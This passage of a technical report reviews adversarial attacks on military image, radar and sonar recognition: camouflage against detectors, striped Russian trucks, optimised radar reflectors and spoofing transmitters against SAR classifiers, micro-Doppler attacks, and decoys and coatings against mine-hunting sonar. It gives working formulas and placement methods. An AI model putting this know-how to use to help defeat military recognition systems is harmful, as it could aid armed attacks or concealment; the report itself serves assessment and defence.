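where $z_k$ is 1 if region $k$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Suppose the wheels have a weight of 0.45, the cab 0.30 and the canvas cover 0.05. Hiding the wheels should then do nine times as much harm to the model as hiding the canvas, although the canvas is the largest thing a person sees. Grad-CAM needs no hidden regions. It uses gradients inside the network to find which of its internal features raise the score for "truck", and maps where in the picture those features occur. An attacker can use LIME with only the model's outputs, while Grad-CAM requires access to its internals.

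Designers can also use these maps to assess existing camouflage. If the wheels still stand out on the map after the truck is covered with a net, the net is in the wrong place. However, each map describes only one model and one picture. Another model may rely on the cab, and once the wheels are hidden, the same model may rely on a feature that previously had little weight. Designers therefore have to repeat the test after each change and on several models. Schwegmann also combines these assessments with tests on human observers and looks for the best trade-off between the two.

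In *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI*, an interview for the defence company Saab, which sells camouflage nets, Schwegmann says he expects adversarial camouflage to supplement classical camouflage, not replace it. He considers adversarial effects "sometimes quite fragile in the real world" because they depend on geometry, distance and the type of sensor. He also sees a problem with ordinary nets, which manufacturers print from a repeating template that a model can learn. More varied nets would remove that clue without being designed to mislead the model, although Saab would profit from selling new ones.

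### Testing camouflage on people and models

The Belgian camouflage project, also allied national work, reviewed the available test methods in *Evaluation Techniques for Modern Military Camouflage* (2025), a paper for a military technology conference in Brno. The paper traces camouflage from naturalistic patterns to designs that account for AI and drones, and describes traditional and newer ways to evaluate it. It concludes that armed forces need methods that assess detection by both people and AI. It also combines measures specific to one setting with measures that apply across settings, since a pattern that does well in a forest may do badly in a town.

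Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to replace them with a model. *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues, 2025), allied national work mostly from TNO, compared human observers with YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector. The researchers digitally inserted a person into photographs of heathland and of Amsterdam. The person's suit was either a single average colour or a blotchy fractal pattern, in colours from one of the two scenes.

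Six observers searched 64 of the pictures. They also reported how far from the person they could look and still recognise the shape as a person, which measures how much it stands out. The detector's confidence rose with this distance (a correlation of 0.76) and fell with search time (−0.65). Two of the six observers had co-written the paper, and none had a military background. In frames from a film of a man in Dutch woodland uniform, the correlation with distance fell to 0.58 and the correlation with search time was too weak to distinguish from chance, but that test used only 14 frames.

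The fractal suit in heathland colours was an exception, because the detector had difficulty finding it in both places, including Amsterdam, where its colours did not match. Human observers, by contrast, found suits in heathland colours slightly faster than suits in city colours when viewing the city scene (0.86 seconds against 0.94). In the city, the detector's confidence even rose as the person in the heathland fractal suit got farther away. Up close, the high-contrast blotches probably broke up the shape of the arms and legs. At a distance, they blurred together and the human outline became visible again.

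A detector can stand in for people when designers compare ordinary patterns, but it would be a poor test of adversarial ones, which lower the detector's score without necessarily making the person harder to see. A designer who trusted the score might choose a suit that people can easily see. *Hiding in Plain Parameters* (Duijnhouwer, 2026), a Dutch thesis written with TNO, makes the related criticism that developers either test a few hand-picked patterns on people or use automated evaluations that may not reflect human perception.

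Most of these tests also lack a real object in real light. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, US Army engineers Yu and Chopra used a cheap substitute for real vehicles, 1/35-scale plastic models of the M2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and the M1064 mortar carrier. They changed the models' appearance, photographed them with a smartphone and gave the pictures to a convolutional network. The technical note, which is allied national work, describes this as an initial foray. Its abstract reports that the physical changes degraded the network's performance but does not give the size of the drop.

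A researcher can repaint a scale model in an afternoon, and at two metres from the camera it appears the same size as a real Bradley at 70 metres. The light, shadows and lens are real, unlike in the digital experiments at FFI and Fraunhofer. But two metres of indoor air do not blur an image as 70 metres of dusty air might, and the scale model lacks the dirt and heat of a real vehicle. If a pattern prevented recognition of the scale model, that would be a good reason to test it on the full-sized vehicle, but not proof that it works there.

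### Striped trucks in Ukraine

Russian forces have tried something similar at full size. From late May 2026, photographs on social media showed Russian army trucks painted with bold stripes. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identified Ural and KAMAZ trucks and at least two designs, one like a zebra and one with leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most outer surfaces, including the wheels and tyres. The photographs appeared as Ukraine was expanding its medium-range drone strikes on supply routes, according to *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

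The paint's purpose is fairly clear, although the Russian army has not explained it in these reports. Pro-Russian bloggers said it was meant to confuse drones that track targets automatically, and outside experts found that likely. Its effect is unknown. One of the bloggers doubted that the stripes would have any effect on modern algorithms and wrote that this could only be learned in combat, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article.

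The main argument for the stripes is that the model's training images probably included no striped trucks. In *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas described the trucks as "out of distribution", meaning unlike those images. Painting the stripes requires no knowledge of the Ukrainian software. By contrast, *TACO* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2024), a Hungarian study and thus allied national work, calculates camouflage for a simulated truck specifically to deceive the detector YOLOv8. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone calculated the Russian stripes.

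Experiments on patterns designed without optimisation give mixed evidence. FFI's checkerboards did not stop classifiers from recognising frigates, and Fraunhofer's random mosaics left people easy to detect. These results suggest bold shapes are not enough. However, TNO's fractal suit did confuse a detector, and the Russian paint covers the wheels and tyres, whereas the checkerboards covered only part of each ship.

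The TNO result also suggests that the stripes would work best at close range. At 2 km, a 30-centimetre stripe is only one and a half pixels wide with the camera in the earlier example, so the truck would look mostly grey. Newdick supposes the paint is meant to prevent detection while a drone searches by itself, usually from farther away. If the software takes over only for the final approach, as one Russian blogger said of Ukraine's Hornet drones, a human operator may already have picked out the truck.

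White stripes also make a dark green truck easy for people to spot. Newdick notes that the stripes make sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. In July, UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) reported that human operators still flew battlefield drones remotely.

Ukraine could also retrain its software. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, but says that retraining would take thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. After that, the stripes could become a reliable sign of a Russian truck. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher quoted by France 24, warned that training too heavily on one pattern might make the software react to a logo on a civilian vehicle. If the Russians changed the design, which would cost them little in paint, Ukraine would have to collect pictures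 again.

Infrared cameras may make the paint irrelevant. Marijan points out that Ukrainian drones reportedly use thermal imaging as well as ordinary cameras, and a thermal camera shows the engine's heat whatever the colour of the bonnet. Paint can change how a surface gives off heat, so the stripes might show up faintly in thermal images, but the reports do not specify what kind of paint the Russians used. Measuring the effect would require comparing losses of striped and plain trucks on the same roads, and counting attacks by human pilots separately from those in which software chose the target, but no such figures are public.

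## Radar recognition: added reflectors and false targets

To mislead software that recognises vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, an attacker on the ground has to change the radio waves that return to the aircraft, and stripes on a truck have almost no effect on those waves.

### How a SAR image forms

Radar measures distance by timing echoes. An object 10 km away returns a pulse after about 67 microseconds, and one 30 cm farther away returns it 2 nanoseconds later. Timing alone can't separate two objects at the same distance. The processor separates them by comparing echoes from different points on the aircraft's flight path, because the distance to each object changes differently as the aircraft flies past.

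This comparison relies on phase, the point in its cycle at which a wave arrives. At a frequency of 9.6 GHz, the waves are 3.1 cm long. Moving an object 8 mm closer shortens the round trip by 16 mm, or half a wavelength, so a trough arrives where there would have been a crest. If the scene contains reflecting points $k$ with strengths $A_k$, at distances $x_k$ and sideways positions $y_k$ from its centre, then the radar's measurement at frequency $f$ and viewing angle $\phi$ is approximately

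$$E(f,\phi)=\sum_k A_k\,e^{-j\frac{4\pi f}{c}\left(x_k\cos\phi+y_k\sin\phi\right)}.$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, $j$ is the square root of −1, and the exponential represents the phase. Every measurement therefore mixes echoes from the whole scene. To calculate the pixel at $(x,y)$, the processor takes each measurement, reverses the phase that an object at that position would have produced, and adds up the results:

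$$I(x,y)=\sum_{f}\sum_{\phi}E(f,\phi)\,e^{+j\frac{4\pi f}{c}\left(x\cos\phi+y\sin\phi\right)}.$$

Echoes from $(x,y)$ are now in step and reinforce one another, while echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel out. The magnitude of $I$ is the pixel's brightness.

The smallest separation the radar can resolve is $c/(2B)$ in distance, where $B$ is the pulse's bandwidth, and about $\lambda/(2\Delta\phi)$ sideways, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $\Delta\phi$ is the change in viewing angle. Resolving 30 cm in both directions at 9.6 GHz requires a bandwidth of 500 MHz and a 3° change in angle. From 10 km away, the aircraft must fly about 520 metres to cover that angle.

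To make a pixel 3 brightness steps brighter, an attacker needs something at that spot to return a stronger echo, which will also spill into neighbouring pixels. Making a pixel darker is harder. The attacker can cover the metal with absorbent material, tilt it so that it reflects the pulse elsewhere, or transmit a wave that cancels the echo. A cancelling wave needs the right phase, and an error equivalent to 8 mm in position would strengthen the echo instead. A reflector lying in the tank's radar shadow adds almost nothing to the image, because the pulses don't reach it.

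Adding a bright point is easy by comparison. Three triangular metal plates that meet at right angles send a radar wave back the way it came, from a wide range of directions. If each of the edges that meet in the corner has length $a$, the strength of the echo, expressed as an area called the radar cross-section, is at most

$$\sigma=\frac{4\pi a^4}{3\lambda^2}.$$

At 9.6 GHz, a reflector with 15 cm edges has a radar cross-section of about 2 square metres. One with 30 cm edges has about 35, because doubling the edge length makes the echo 16 times as strong. A crew could bolt either to a hull. It is harder to work out where a few of them would change the software's answer.

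### MSTAR and SAMPLE

Most researchers in this area use radar images from Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR), an American collection from the 1990s. It shows ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank, from all sides at a resolution of 30 cm. The usual split has 2,747 images for training and 2,425 for testing. The radar pointed down at 17° for the training images and 15° for the test images, so the two sets differ little. Many classifiers score above 97%.

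Those scores may partly reflect the fields where the vehicles stood. According to *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, some methods classified MSTAR images well even when the targets were hidden, which suggests a bias in the dataset. If all images of one vehicle type show the same patch of ground, a classifier can learn to recognise the ground. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues developed tools to examine how much a network relies on the target, its shadow and the background. This is allied national work from the UK Defence Academy, Thales and others.

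This bias can make attack tests misleading. An attack that changes every pixel may succeed by altering the background, which a tank crew can't do. Reflectors on the tank may fail to fool a classifier that relies mostly on the surrounding grass. The classifier would then look robust, although it might also fail if the tank moved to another field.

*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes a dataset that adds simulated images to part of MSTAR. SAMPLE's developers corrected errors in detailed computer models of the MSTAR vehicles, then calculated how radar pulses would reflect off each one. Researchers can compare a simulated T-72 with a real one from the same angle, which helps them check whether a recognition model trained on simulated images will work on real ones. But a simulation depends on assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings. A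 real tank may have an open hatch, a dented side skirt or a toolbox on the hull, and each can add or remove a bright point in the radar image.

### Changing the pixels

Digital attacks on radar images ignore these physical limits. *Adversarial attack on GNN-based SAR image classifier* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on a graph neural network, which treats an image as a set of linked points and passes information between neighbours. This is allied national work, by researchers at the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory. With access to the network's gradients, they applied the fast gradient sign method to the 2,425 MSTAR test images.

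Accuracy fell from 99.09% to 11.79%, although no pixel changed by as much as 3 of 255 brightness steps. Guessing among the ten vehicle types would give about 10%. TNO's universal pattern needed 8 steps to hide almost every vehicle in infrared video, but it had to work on many frames, whereas the changes here were calculated separately for each image.

A change this small would be hard for an analyst to notice. SAR images are grainy even without an attack, because echoes from the many small surfaces within each pixel reinforce or cancel one another at random. This grain may make a pixel attack easier to hide in a radar image than in a clear photograph. However, the experiment was entirely digital.

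*Entropy-Based Bayesian Model Averaging for Enhancing Classification Resilience Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Oveis, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the Italian research consortium CNIT that used the same one-step method and test set. Changes of about 5 brightness steps reduced the accuracy of a simple convolutional network from 97% to 46%, a smaller drop than the graph network's, even though the changes were larger. This is also national work from an allied country, without a radar trial. The two experiments used different networks and prepared the images differently, so the results don't show that graph networks are generally more fragile.

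The Italian results for individual vehicle types are more worrying than the average. The attack reduced the share of images of one type that the network recognised from 95% to 9%. The network still recognised 78% of the images of another type, but it also gave that label to many images of other vehicles, so only 38% of the images with the label showed that type. An operator could therefore see a report of a large force made up mostly of one vehicle type when several types were present.

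The altered images also reduced the accuracy of four other networks, but by less than they did for the network the researchers had targeted. The CNIT laboratory has applied the same kind of pixel attack to ship recognition, as Oveis, Meucci and colleagues describe in the slides for *Advancing Radar Cybersecurity*.

### Adding reflectors to the vehicle

The American team then looked for an attack that someone could carry out on the ground. In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) argue that an enemy can't easily break into a radar system to alter its images, and would do better to attach a few reflectors to the vehicle. They simulated the radar image of one, two or three reflectors and added it to a real MSTAR image.

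Seven numbers describe each reflector: its strength, its position in two directions, its length, its orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and viewing angle. The software starts with reflectors at random points on the vehicle and adjusts these numbers step by step, as an iterated pixel attack adjusts brightness values, until the classifier assigns low confidence to the correct type and all the reflectors are on the vehicle.

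Without a rule about position, the reflectors tend to drift into the shadow, whose outline tells a classifier a lot about the vehicle's shape. A real reflector would be almost invisible there. The shadow also moves when the aircraft approaches from another side, and a reflector on the ground stays behind when the tank drives away. To prevent this drift, the researchers gave each reflector a score for its position:

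$$S(x,y)=\min\left(\sum_{(x',y')\in M}e^{-\frac{(x-x')^2+(y-y')^2}{2s^2}},\;0.5\right).$$

$M$ is the set of pixels that belong to the vehicle, and $s$, which the researchers set to 0.4 pixels, determines how sharply the score falls at its edge. A reflector on the vehicle scores 0.5, while one that is a full pixel outside a straight edge scores about 0.05. With $N$ reflectors, the software maximises

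$$L(x+r,y)+\frac{10}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S(x_i,y_i),$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss, $x$ in the first term is the original image, $y$ its correct label, and $r$ the simulated image of the reflectors. For a single reflector, moving one pixel off the tank reduces the second term by about 4.5. The move pays only if it makes the classifier's probability for the correct type about ninety times smaller.

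The team had full knowledge of the nine classifiers and tested each on the same 100 images, ten of each vehicle type. All nine had classified these images correctly before the attack, so the success rates don't include errors they already made. The table averages the results over all nine. For comparison, it includes an earlier method without the position score, from *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), by Peng, Peng and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology.

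| Reflectors | Average success with position score | Lowest and highest classifier | Average success of earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% and 89% | 45% |
| 2 | 82% | 72% and 96% | 54% |
| 3 | 87% | 77% and 100% | 63% |

One well-placed reflector was enough in two thirds of cases, and three misled the graph network on 78 of the 100 images. The pixel attack had made the same kind of network wrong on about 88% of the images it originally classified correctly, so limiting the attacker to three points on the vehicle seems to have weakened the attack surprisingly little. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the network and different numbers of images.

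The lead over the earlier method is partly due to the test's rules. Before scoring each attack, Ye and colleagues deleted every reflector that was not on the vehicle. The earlier method had chosen positions without that restriction, so it sometimes lost reflectors it relied on. The test is a fair measure of whether the earlier method produces usable positions, but not of how strong it is when it can place reflectors anywhere in the scene.

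The success rates are also hard to attribute to the calculated placement, because the experiment had no control with reflectors at random points on the vehicle. A bright point anywhere on the hull changes the image, and some classifiers might fail regardless of its position. If randomly placed reflectors also succeeded half the time, a crew could skip the calculation and attach a few corner reflectors anywhere.

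The images of the vehicles came from real flights, but the team simulated everything it added to them, including the reflectors. It summed the greyscale image of the vehicle and the image of the reflectors, which leaves out an important effect, the interference between their echoes. In a receiver, the waves combine before the processor calculates brightness. If part of the hull returns an echo of strength 10 and the reflector one of strength 6, adding the images always gives 16, but real waves can give anything from 4 to 16, depending on their phases. Moving the reflector by 8 mm can change the result from one extreme to the other. Placing the reflector on a dark part of the hull would avoid most of this problem, since there is little echo to interfere with.

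The software calculated a separate set of reflectors for each image, so a crew would also have to know the aircraft's direction of approach, have a radar image of its own tank from that side, and have a copy of the classifier. Turning the tank by a few degrees may make the reflectors ineffective. The team acknowledges that it considered only fixed directions and stationary targets. It didn't test whether the reflectors transfer between classifiers, nor did it test reflectors trained for many angles, as Johns Hopkins APL did with patches.

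Some of the calculated reflectors may be impossible to build. In the scattering model, certain values of the frequency term correspond to simple shapes such as a flat plate, a cylinder or a three-sided corner. The search can stop between these values, where no simple shape matches, and the study doesn't convert the calculated strengths into sizes of metal plates. It also uses a two-dimensional model, whereas a real reflector has height, which affects where its echo appears in the image. *SAR-AE-SFP*, a Chinese study by Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), simulates the three-dimensional imaging process to address this kind of objection.

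These gaps make the 87% an unreliable prediction of field results, but the idea remains plausible. Metal corners are cheap, and crews already carry spare track links, boxes and tools on the outside of their vehicles. A first field trial could fly a radar past the same parked vehicle three times, once with the vehicle bare, once with reflectors at calculated points and once with the same reflectors at random points.

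### Putting a vehicle in an empty field

Unlike reflectors, which alter the image of a real tank, spoofing can add a tank to the radar image of an empty field. A transmitter on the ground receives the radar's pulse, stores it briefly and sends back a copy. A delay of 0.2 microseconds makes the copy appear to come from an object 30 metres behind the transmitter. The transmitter doesn't need much power because its signal weakens only on the way back to the aircraft, whereas a real echo weakens in both directions.

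Shifting the false object sideways is harder. To make it appear 10 metres to one side of the transmitter, the transmitter must gradually change the copies' phase by about 33 full cycles while the aircraft covers its 3° of viewing angle. A 10% error in the attackers' estimate of how fast that angle changes would put the object at 9 or 11 metres. To imitate a tank convincingly, the transmitter must produce many bright points at once, each with its own delay and phase changes.

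Doom, Szul and Borth (2023), in *SATEN*, tested how convolutional networks respond to such virtual vehicles. They used the SAMPLE V2 dataset and created each virtual vehicle by adding its expected radar returns to those from the background. Unlike the method in the reflector study, this one combines the waves before calculating brightness, so they can reinforce or cancel one another as they would in a receiver. The abstract does not mention a transmitter, a test with a working radar or a NATO body. The use of American data suggests allied national work.

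Networks trained on real vehicles did not classify the virtual ones accurately. A spoofer needs the right label to suggest that a tank battalion has arrived, but a false T-72 labelled as a truck is still a false target, and its detection may be enough to waste the opponent's time.

A network trained on real vehicles identified spoofed images with over 95% accuracy, using its confidence values and the known proportion of spoofed images. A tester who knows that 300 of 1,000 images are spoofed can flag the 300 with the lowest confidence, but an operator doesn't know the proportion. If only 5 of the 1,000 were spoofed, flagging 300 would produce at least 295 false alarms. The 95% accuracy would therefore not carry over to the field without a reliable way to set the confidence threshold.

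Doom and colleagues also trained a network specifically for the task. It separated real from spoofed images with more than 99.9% accuracy and identified the vehicle type with over 99.5% accuracy. The abstract doesn't identify the features the network used. It may have relied on shadows, since a real tank casts one, but adding a tank's returns to an empty field leaves the ground behind it as bright as before. An opponent couldn't easily fake the shadow, because a transmitter would have to cancel the echoes from every patch of ground in it. The network may instead have detected a regular trace left by the method of inserting the vehicles, which might be absent from a real transmitter's signal.

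Even with 99.9% accuracy, the software would flag about as many real vehicles as false ones if one image in every thousand were spoofed. An analyst could check the flagged images, but if the software deletes them, an opponent could benefit from making real tanks look spoofed, perhaps by parking them where a building or a slope hides their shadows. Nobody appears to have published a test of this tactic.

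### Recognising targets by their movement

Some radars recognise a target by the way it moves instead of by its image. An object that approaches at speed $v$ raises the frequency of the echo by

$$f_D=\frac{2vf}{c},$$

which is called the Doppler shift. At 9.6 GHz, an arm swinging at 2 metres per second shifts the echo by 128 Hz. The torso, the legs and the other arm move at different speeds, and together they produce a changing pattern of shifts known as a micro-Doppler signature. Drones have such signatures too, because their rotors turn.

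*Robustness of deep neural networks for micro-Doppler radar classification (2022)*, by Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues at the University of Strathclyde, compared two ways of presenting micro-Doppler signatures to a neural network. The study is allied national work with British research council funding, and it concerns people, not military targets. It used 1,752 public radar recordings of people walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling. The recordings came from a real radar, but the attack altered the networks' input digitally.

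The first representation, Doppler-time, shows which speeds are present at each moment. The second, a cadence-velocity diagram, shows how often each speed recurs, such as a leg that swings forward once a second. If $D(t,v)$ is the Doppler-time signal at time $t$ and speed $v$, the diagram is

$$C(q,v)=\left|\int D(t,v)\,e^{-j2\pi qt}\,dt\right|,$$

where $q$ is the number of repetitions per second. Starting the recording slightly later changes only the phase of the integral, and the vertical bars discard the phase. The network therefore can't learn to rely on the exact moment at which a movement starts.

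The attack had full access to the network, took 20 gradient steps and could change each input value by up to 0.1. The next table shows the accuracy of two convolutional networks with ordinary training. The last column shows accuracy under transfer, where the changes were calculated on the other network.

| Network and input | No attack | Direct attack | Attack made for the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
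| A, Doppler-time | 86% | 0% | 39% |
| A, cadence-velocity | 88% | 58% | 85% |
| B, Doppler-time | 89% | 0% | 41% |
| B, cadence-velocity | 85% | 27% | 79% |

Cadence-velocity diagrams prevented total failure under attack and barely reduced accuracy otherwise. They also made transferred attacks much less effective. Czerkawski and colleagues call the models that use them "naturally more immune", since the diagrams help without any special training. (Adversarial training raised accuracy under direct attack to about 80% with this input.) But network B still misclassified nearly three quarters of the attacked signatures, so the networks remain vulnerable.

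Part of the gap may come from the test. The limit of 0.1 applied to both inputs, but one contains the real and imaginary parts of a signal and the other contains magnitudes, so the same limit need not allow an equally strong disturbance in both. A fairer test would change the radar signal by a fixed amount and then calculate both representations from it. This would also be closer to a physical attack, since an opponent can add a moving reflector to a scene but can't edit the diagram directly.

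The Strathclyde experiments also revealed a weakness that can be exploited without gradients. When the researchers shifted the signature of someone picking up an object to a higher overall speed, both Doppler-time networks classified it as walking with high confidence. The networks had learned to associate walking with speed more than with the rhythm of the limbs. A person bending down on a moving cart might cause a similar error. The military equivalent would be a target that changes its speed to resemble something else, which is far easier than calculating a perturbation, but the study didn't test vehicles or drones.

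### NATO's radar groups

NATO groups worked on radar recognition long before these attack studies. *Ground Target Automatic Recognition by Radar*, by Kempf, Vignaud and colleagues (2008), is the final report of NATO task group SET-053. The group brought together specialists from more than ten NATO countries and organisations to evaluate classification algorithms on SAR images. Researchers first described adversarial examples for modern image networks about five years later, so the group could hardly have tested them.

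Later task groups studied ways to get more information about a target. *Introduction to multi dimensional radar imaging*, a book chapter linked to SET-196 and SET-250, covers radars that use several channels, sites or polarisations (orientations of the radio wave). Such radars could make the reflector attack harder. Three reflectors designed to mislead an aircraft to the north would also have to mislead a receiver to the east, where the tank's bright points are different and its hull may hide one of the reflectors. A three-sided metal corner also changes a wave's polarisation in a characteristic way, which a suitable radar could recognise. The expectation that the groups' work offers some protection is based on this reasoning rather than on attack tests.

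The published abstracts of two more recent task groups, SET-283 and SET-288, describe recognition methods and shared data but don't mention attack tests. Shared data helps nations that can't afford to collect their own, but it may also create shared weaknesses. In the Strathclyde study, two different networks trained on the same Doppler-time recordings were vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples. An opponent who obtained NATO's shared images could train a substitute model on them and look for attacks that transfer to several nations' classifiers.

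An abstract can omit a chapter on attacks, so these two are weak evidence that the groups ran no such tests. The groups' full reports and the papers from the NATO radar meeting SET-273 would be better evidence. Access to NATO's specialist meetings can also be limited. NATO STO made SET-319, a 2023 radar meeting whose topics included recognition algorithms, invitation-only and generally restricted attendance to citizens of member nations.

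## Sonar recognition: mine hunting and decoys

Seawater quickly absorbs radio waves, so navies search for mines and submarines with sound. Active sonar sends out pulses and records the echoes, while passive sonar only picks up sounds already in the water. A minelayer has to deceive active sonar with an object on the seabed, whereas a submarine evading passive sonar can emit sound to deceive it.

### How a mine appears in a sonar image

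A mine-hunting underwater drone travels some metres above the seabed and sends sound pulses out to each side. Sound travels about 1,500 metres a second in water, so an echo from 75 metres away returns after a tenth of a second. In side-scan sonar, the echoes of each pulse form one line of the image, and the drone adds lines as it moves. The beam widens with distance, which smears distant objects. Synthetic aperture sonar avoids this by combining the echoes of many pulses, as SAR does. According to Aubard, Madureira and colleagues (2024), in *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*, this eases the usual trade-off between detail and range, since high frequencies show more detail but do not carry as far.

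The side of a mine that faces the drone returns a strong echo, called the highlight. The mine also keeps sound from reaching the seabed behind it, which stays dark. If the drone is at height $H$ and a mine of height $h$ lies at horizontal distance $R$, the shadow has length

$$L=\frac{hR}{H-h}.$$

A mine half a metre high casts a shadow 3.2 metres long when the drone is 60 metres away and 10 metres above the seabed. The shadow is a stretched outline of the mine, so it can reveal a shape that is hard to make out in the highlight.

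### CMRE's recognition networks

CMRE collected images with MUSCLE, a synthetic aperture sonar on an underwater drone. MUSCLE works at around 300 kHz, with a bandwidth of 60 kHz, enough to separate points whose distances from the sonar differ by 1.25 cm. Software first picks out small areas that might contain a mine, and a neural network then scores each one as target or clutter, such as a rock.

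In *Additional Representations for Improving Synthetic Aperture Sonar Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gerg and Williams (2018) tested convolutional neural networks on about 56,000 sonar image crops, each showing 5 by 5 metres of seabed. Williams worked at NATO's CMRE, and NATO's Allied Command Transformation paid for part of the research. The training images came from eight naval exercises between 2008 and 2013, and the test images from five between 2014 and 2017.

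A network with only about 11,000 weights gave a random target a higher score than a random piece of clutter 98.4% of the time. On average, a target still ranked below about 370 of the 23,099 pieces of clutter in the test set. On one of the five exercises, the figure was 94.6%. Using a measure of the image's texture raised it to 98.1%, as did starting from a network already trained on photographs. All these figures are probably a little high, because the researchers used the test images to decide when to stop training.

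The network had learned to detect a highlight next to a shadow, and Gerg and Williams saw this pattern when they mapped its weights. It also sorted objects roughly into spheres, wedges and cylinders without having been given those labels.

Williams (2021) reported in *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* that very small networks matched or beat a human expert on images collected at sea. This report counts the paper as allied national work because Penn State University lists it among its research, though Williams may have done some of the work while at CMRE.

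Larger networks have since done better. In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026), an allied national study from the United States, the researchers trained networks on two regions of seabed and tested them on a third. The best network reached an average precision of 0.895, compared with 0.554 for a tiny network from earlier research. The researchers chose the training settings based on results from the test regions, so performance on an unseen seabed may be lower.

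Every network in that study improved when it started from weights trained on ordinary photographs. Anyone can download such weights, which gives an attacker part of what they need for a grey-box attack, although sonar images of mines are much harder to get.

### What a minelayer can change

A minelayer can choose a mine's shape, coating, burial depth and location, but can't edit the sonar image inside the drone. They have to make these choices before they know which way the drone will pass.

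A mine with a new shape might fool a network that has never seen it, but perhaps only until the network is retrained. *Deep Transfer Learning Across Targets and Sensors with Synthetic Aperture Sonar Data* (Williams, 2023), allied national work from Penn State, describes a network trained on three geometric shapes and then retrained to recognise rectangular blocks. As few as 50 images of the blocks were enough. With 1,213 images, the network also recognised the old shapes as well as before, but the paper reports no such check for the smaller set. To get 50 images of a new mine, a navy would have to find one or build a copy, then scan it from many sides.

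Burial shortens a mine's shadow. If the mine in the earlier example sinks halfway into the sand, its shadow shrinks from 3.2 to 1.5 metres. Currents often cause this by washing sand from under the mine. Complete burial removes the shadow and much of the highlight at high frequencies. Lower frequencies penetrate mud better but show less detail. Some sonars build a three-dimensional image that extends into the sediment, and *Three-dimensional convolutional neural networks for target classification with volumetric sonar data* describes small networks for such images.

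An absorbent coating can weaken the highlight but can't remove the shadow, because sound that the coating absorbs doesn't reach the seabed behind the mine either. The coating might still work against software that looks for strong echoes first. The program that selected the image crops in Williams's 2023 study was essentially a detector of strong echoes, so an image of a well-coated mine might never reach the network. Cancelling the echo with a transmitter would be even harder than with radar, because sound waves at 300 kHz are only 5 mm long.

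The surroundings can also hide a mine. If the drone is 10 metres above the seabed, a rock one metre high and 50 metres away casts a sonar shadow 5.6 metres long. A mine half a metre high is completely hidden if it lies within about 2.7 metres behind the rock. A second pass on the other side can reveal the mine, because it then lies in front of the rock.

A strong reflector near a mine might make the mine's shadow hard to detect because of how software rescales the image. Moore and colleagues rescaled each crop so that its brightest point became 255 and its darkest 0. If the mine's echo has a strength of 100, the seabed 5 and the shadow 0, the seabed ends up about 13 brightness steps above the shadow. Adding a reflector with a strength of 1,000 reduces that difference to about one step, and the shadow almost vanishes. The reflector would attract attention, but the network might dismiss the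 crop as clutter. Gerg and Williams compressed the range of brightness before classification, which should weaken this attack, but none of these studies tested it.

These limits rule out most attacks that work on pixels. A cylinder two metres long and half a metre thick covers about 4% of a 5-metre crop, and its shadow covers perhaps another quarter of the crop. The minelayer can change the shadow's outline but can't draw a pattern inside it.

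### Decoys on the seabed

A decoy can be as simple as an oil drum filled with concrete. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of mine-shaped objects and 2% of rocks. In an area with 10 mines and 1,000 rocks, it flags about 30 objects. If the minelayer adds 100 drums, it flags about 125. If a diver or small underwater vehicle takes an hour to inspect each object, the work grows from about 30 hours to 125.

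Better training is unlikely to stop the networks from reporting drums as mines. A drum has the shape of a mine, and a network that learned to ignore drums might also ignore cylindrical mines. The targets in naval exercises are presumably dummies too, in which case the networks have been trained to report this kind of object. In clear water, a camera at close range could distinguish a drum from a mine, but the navy would still have to send a camera to each drum.

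### Altered sonar images

No NATO test of a deliberate attack on a sonar recogniser appears to be public. Research from elsewhere is also scarce, with Aubard, Madureira and colleagues counting only four papers on adversarial attacks against sonar recognition by December 2024. One of them, *Training with Noise Adversarial Network* (2020), generates disturbances mainly to improve a detector's training.

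*Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (2023), by Ma, Jiang and Yu, comes from China, outside the alliance. Their attack starts from a model of how the image forms. In the usual version of this model, the brightness of a point is

$$I=\Phi\,\rho\,\cos\theta,$$

where $\Phi$ is the amount of sound that reaches the point, $\rho$ is how well the surface reflects it, and $\theta$ is the angle between the incoming sound and a line perpendicular to the surface. The software splits an image into three such quantities, calculates how each affects the classifier's loss, changes them and rebuilds the image.

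On a set of side-scan images with three categories, the one-step version reduced a ResNet-101 classifier's accuracy to 7.3% and the iterated version reduced it to zero. Guessing would give about 33% if the categories were equally common. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded 97% of the time.

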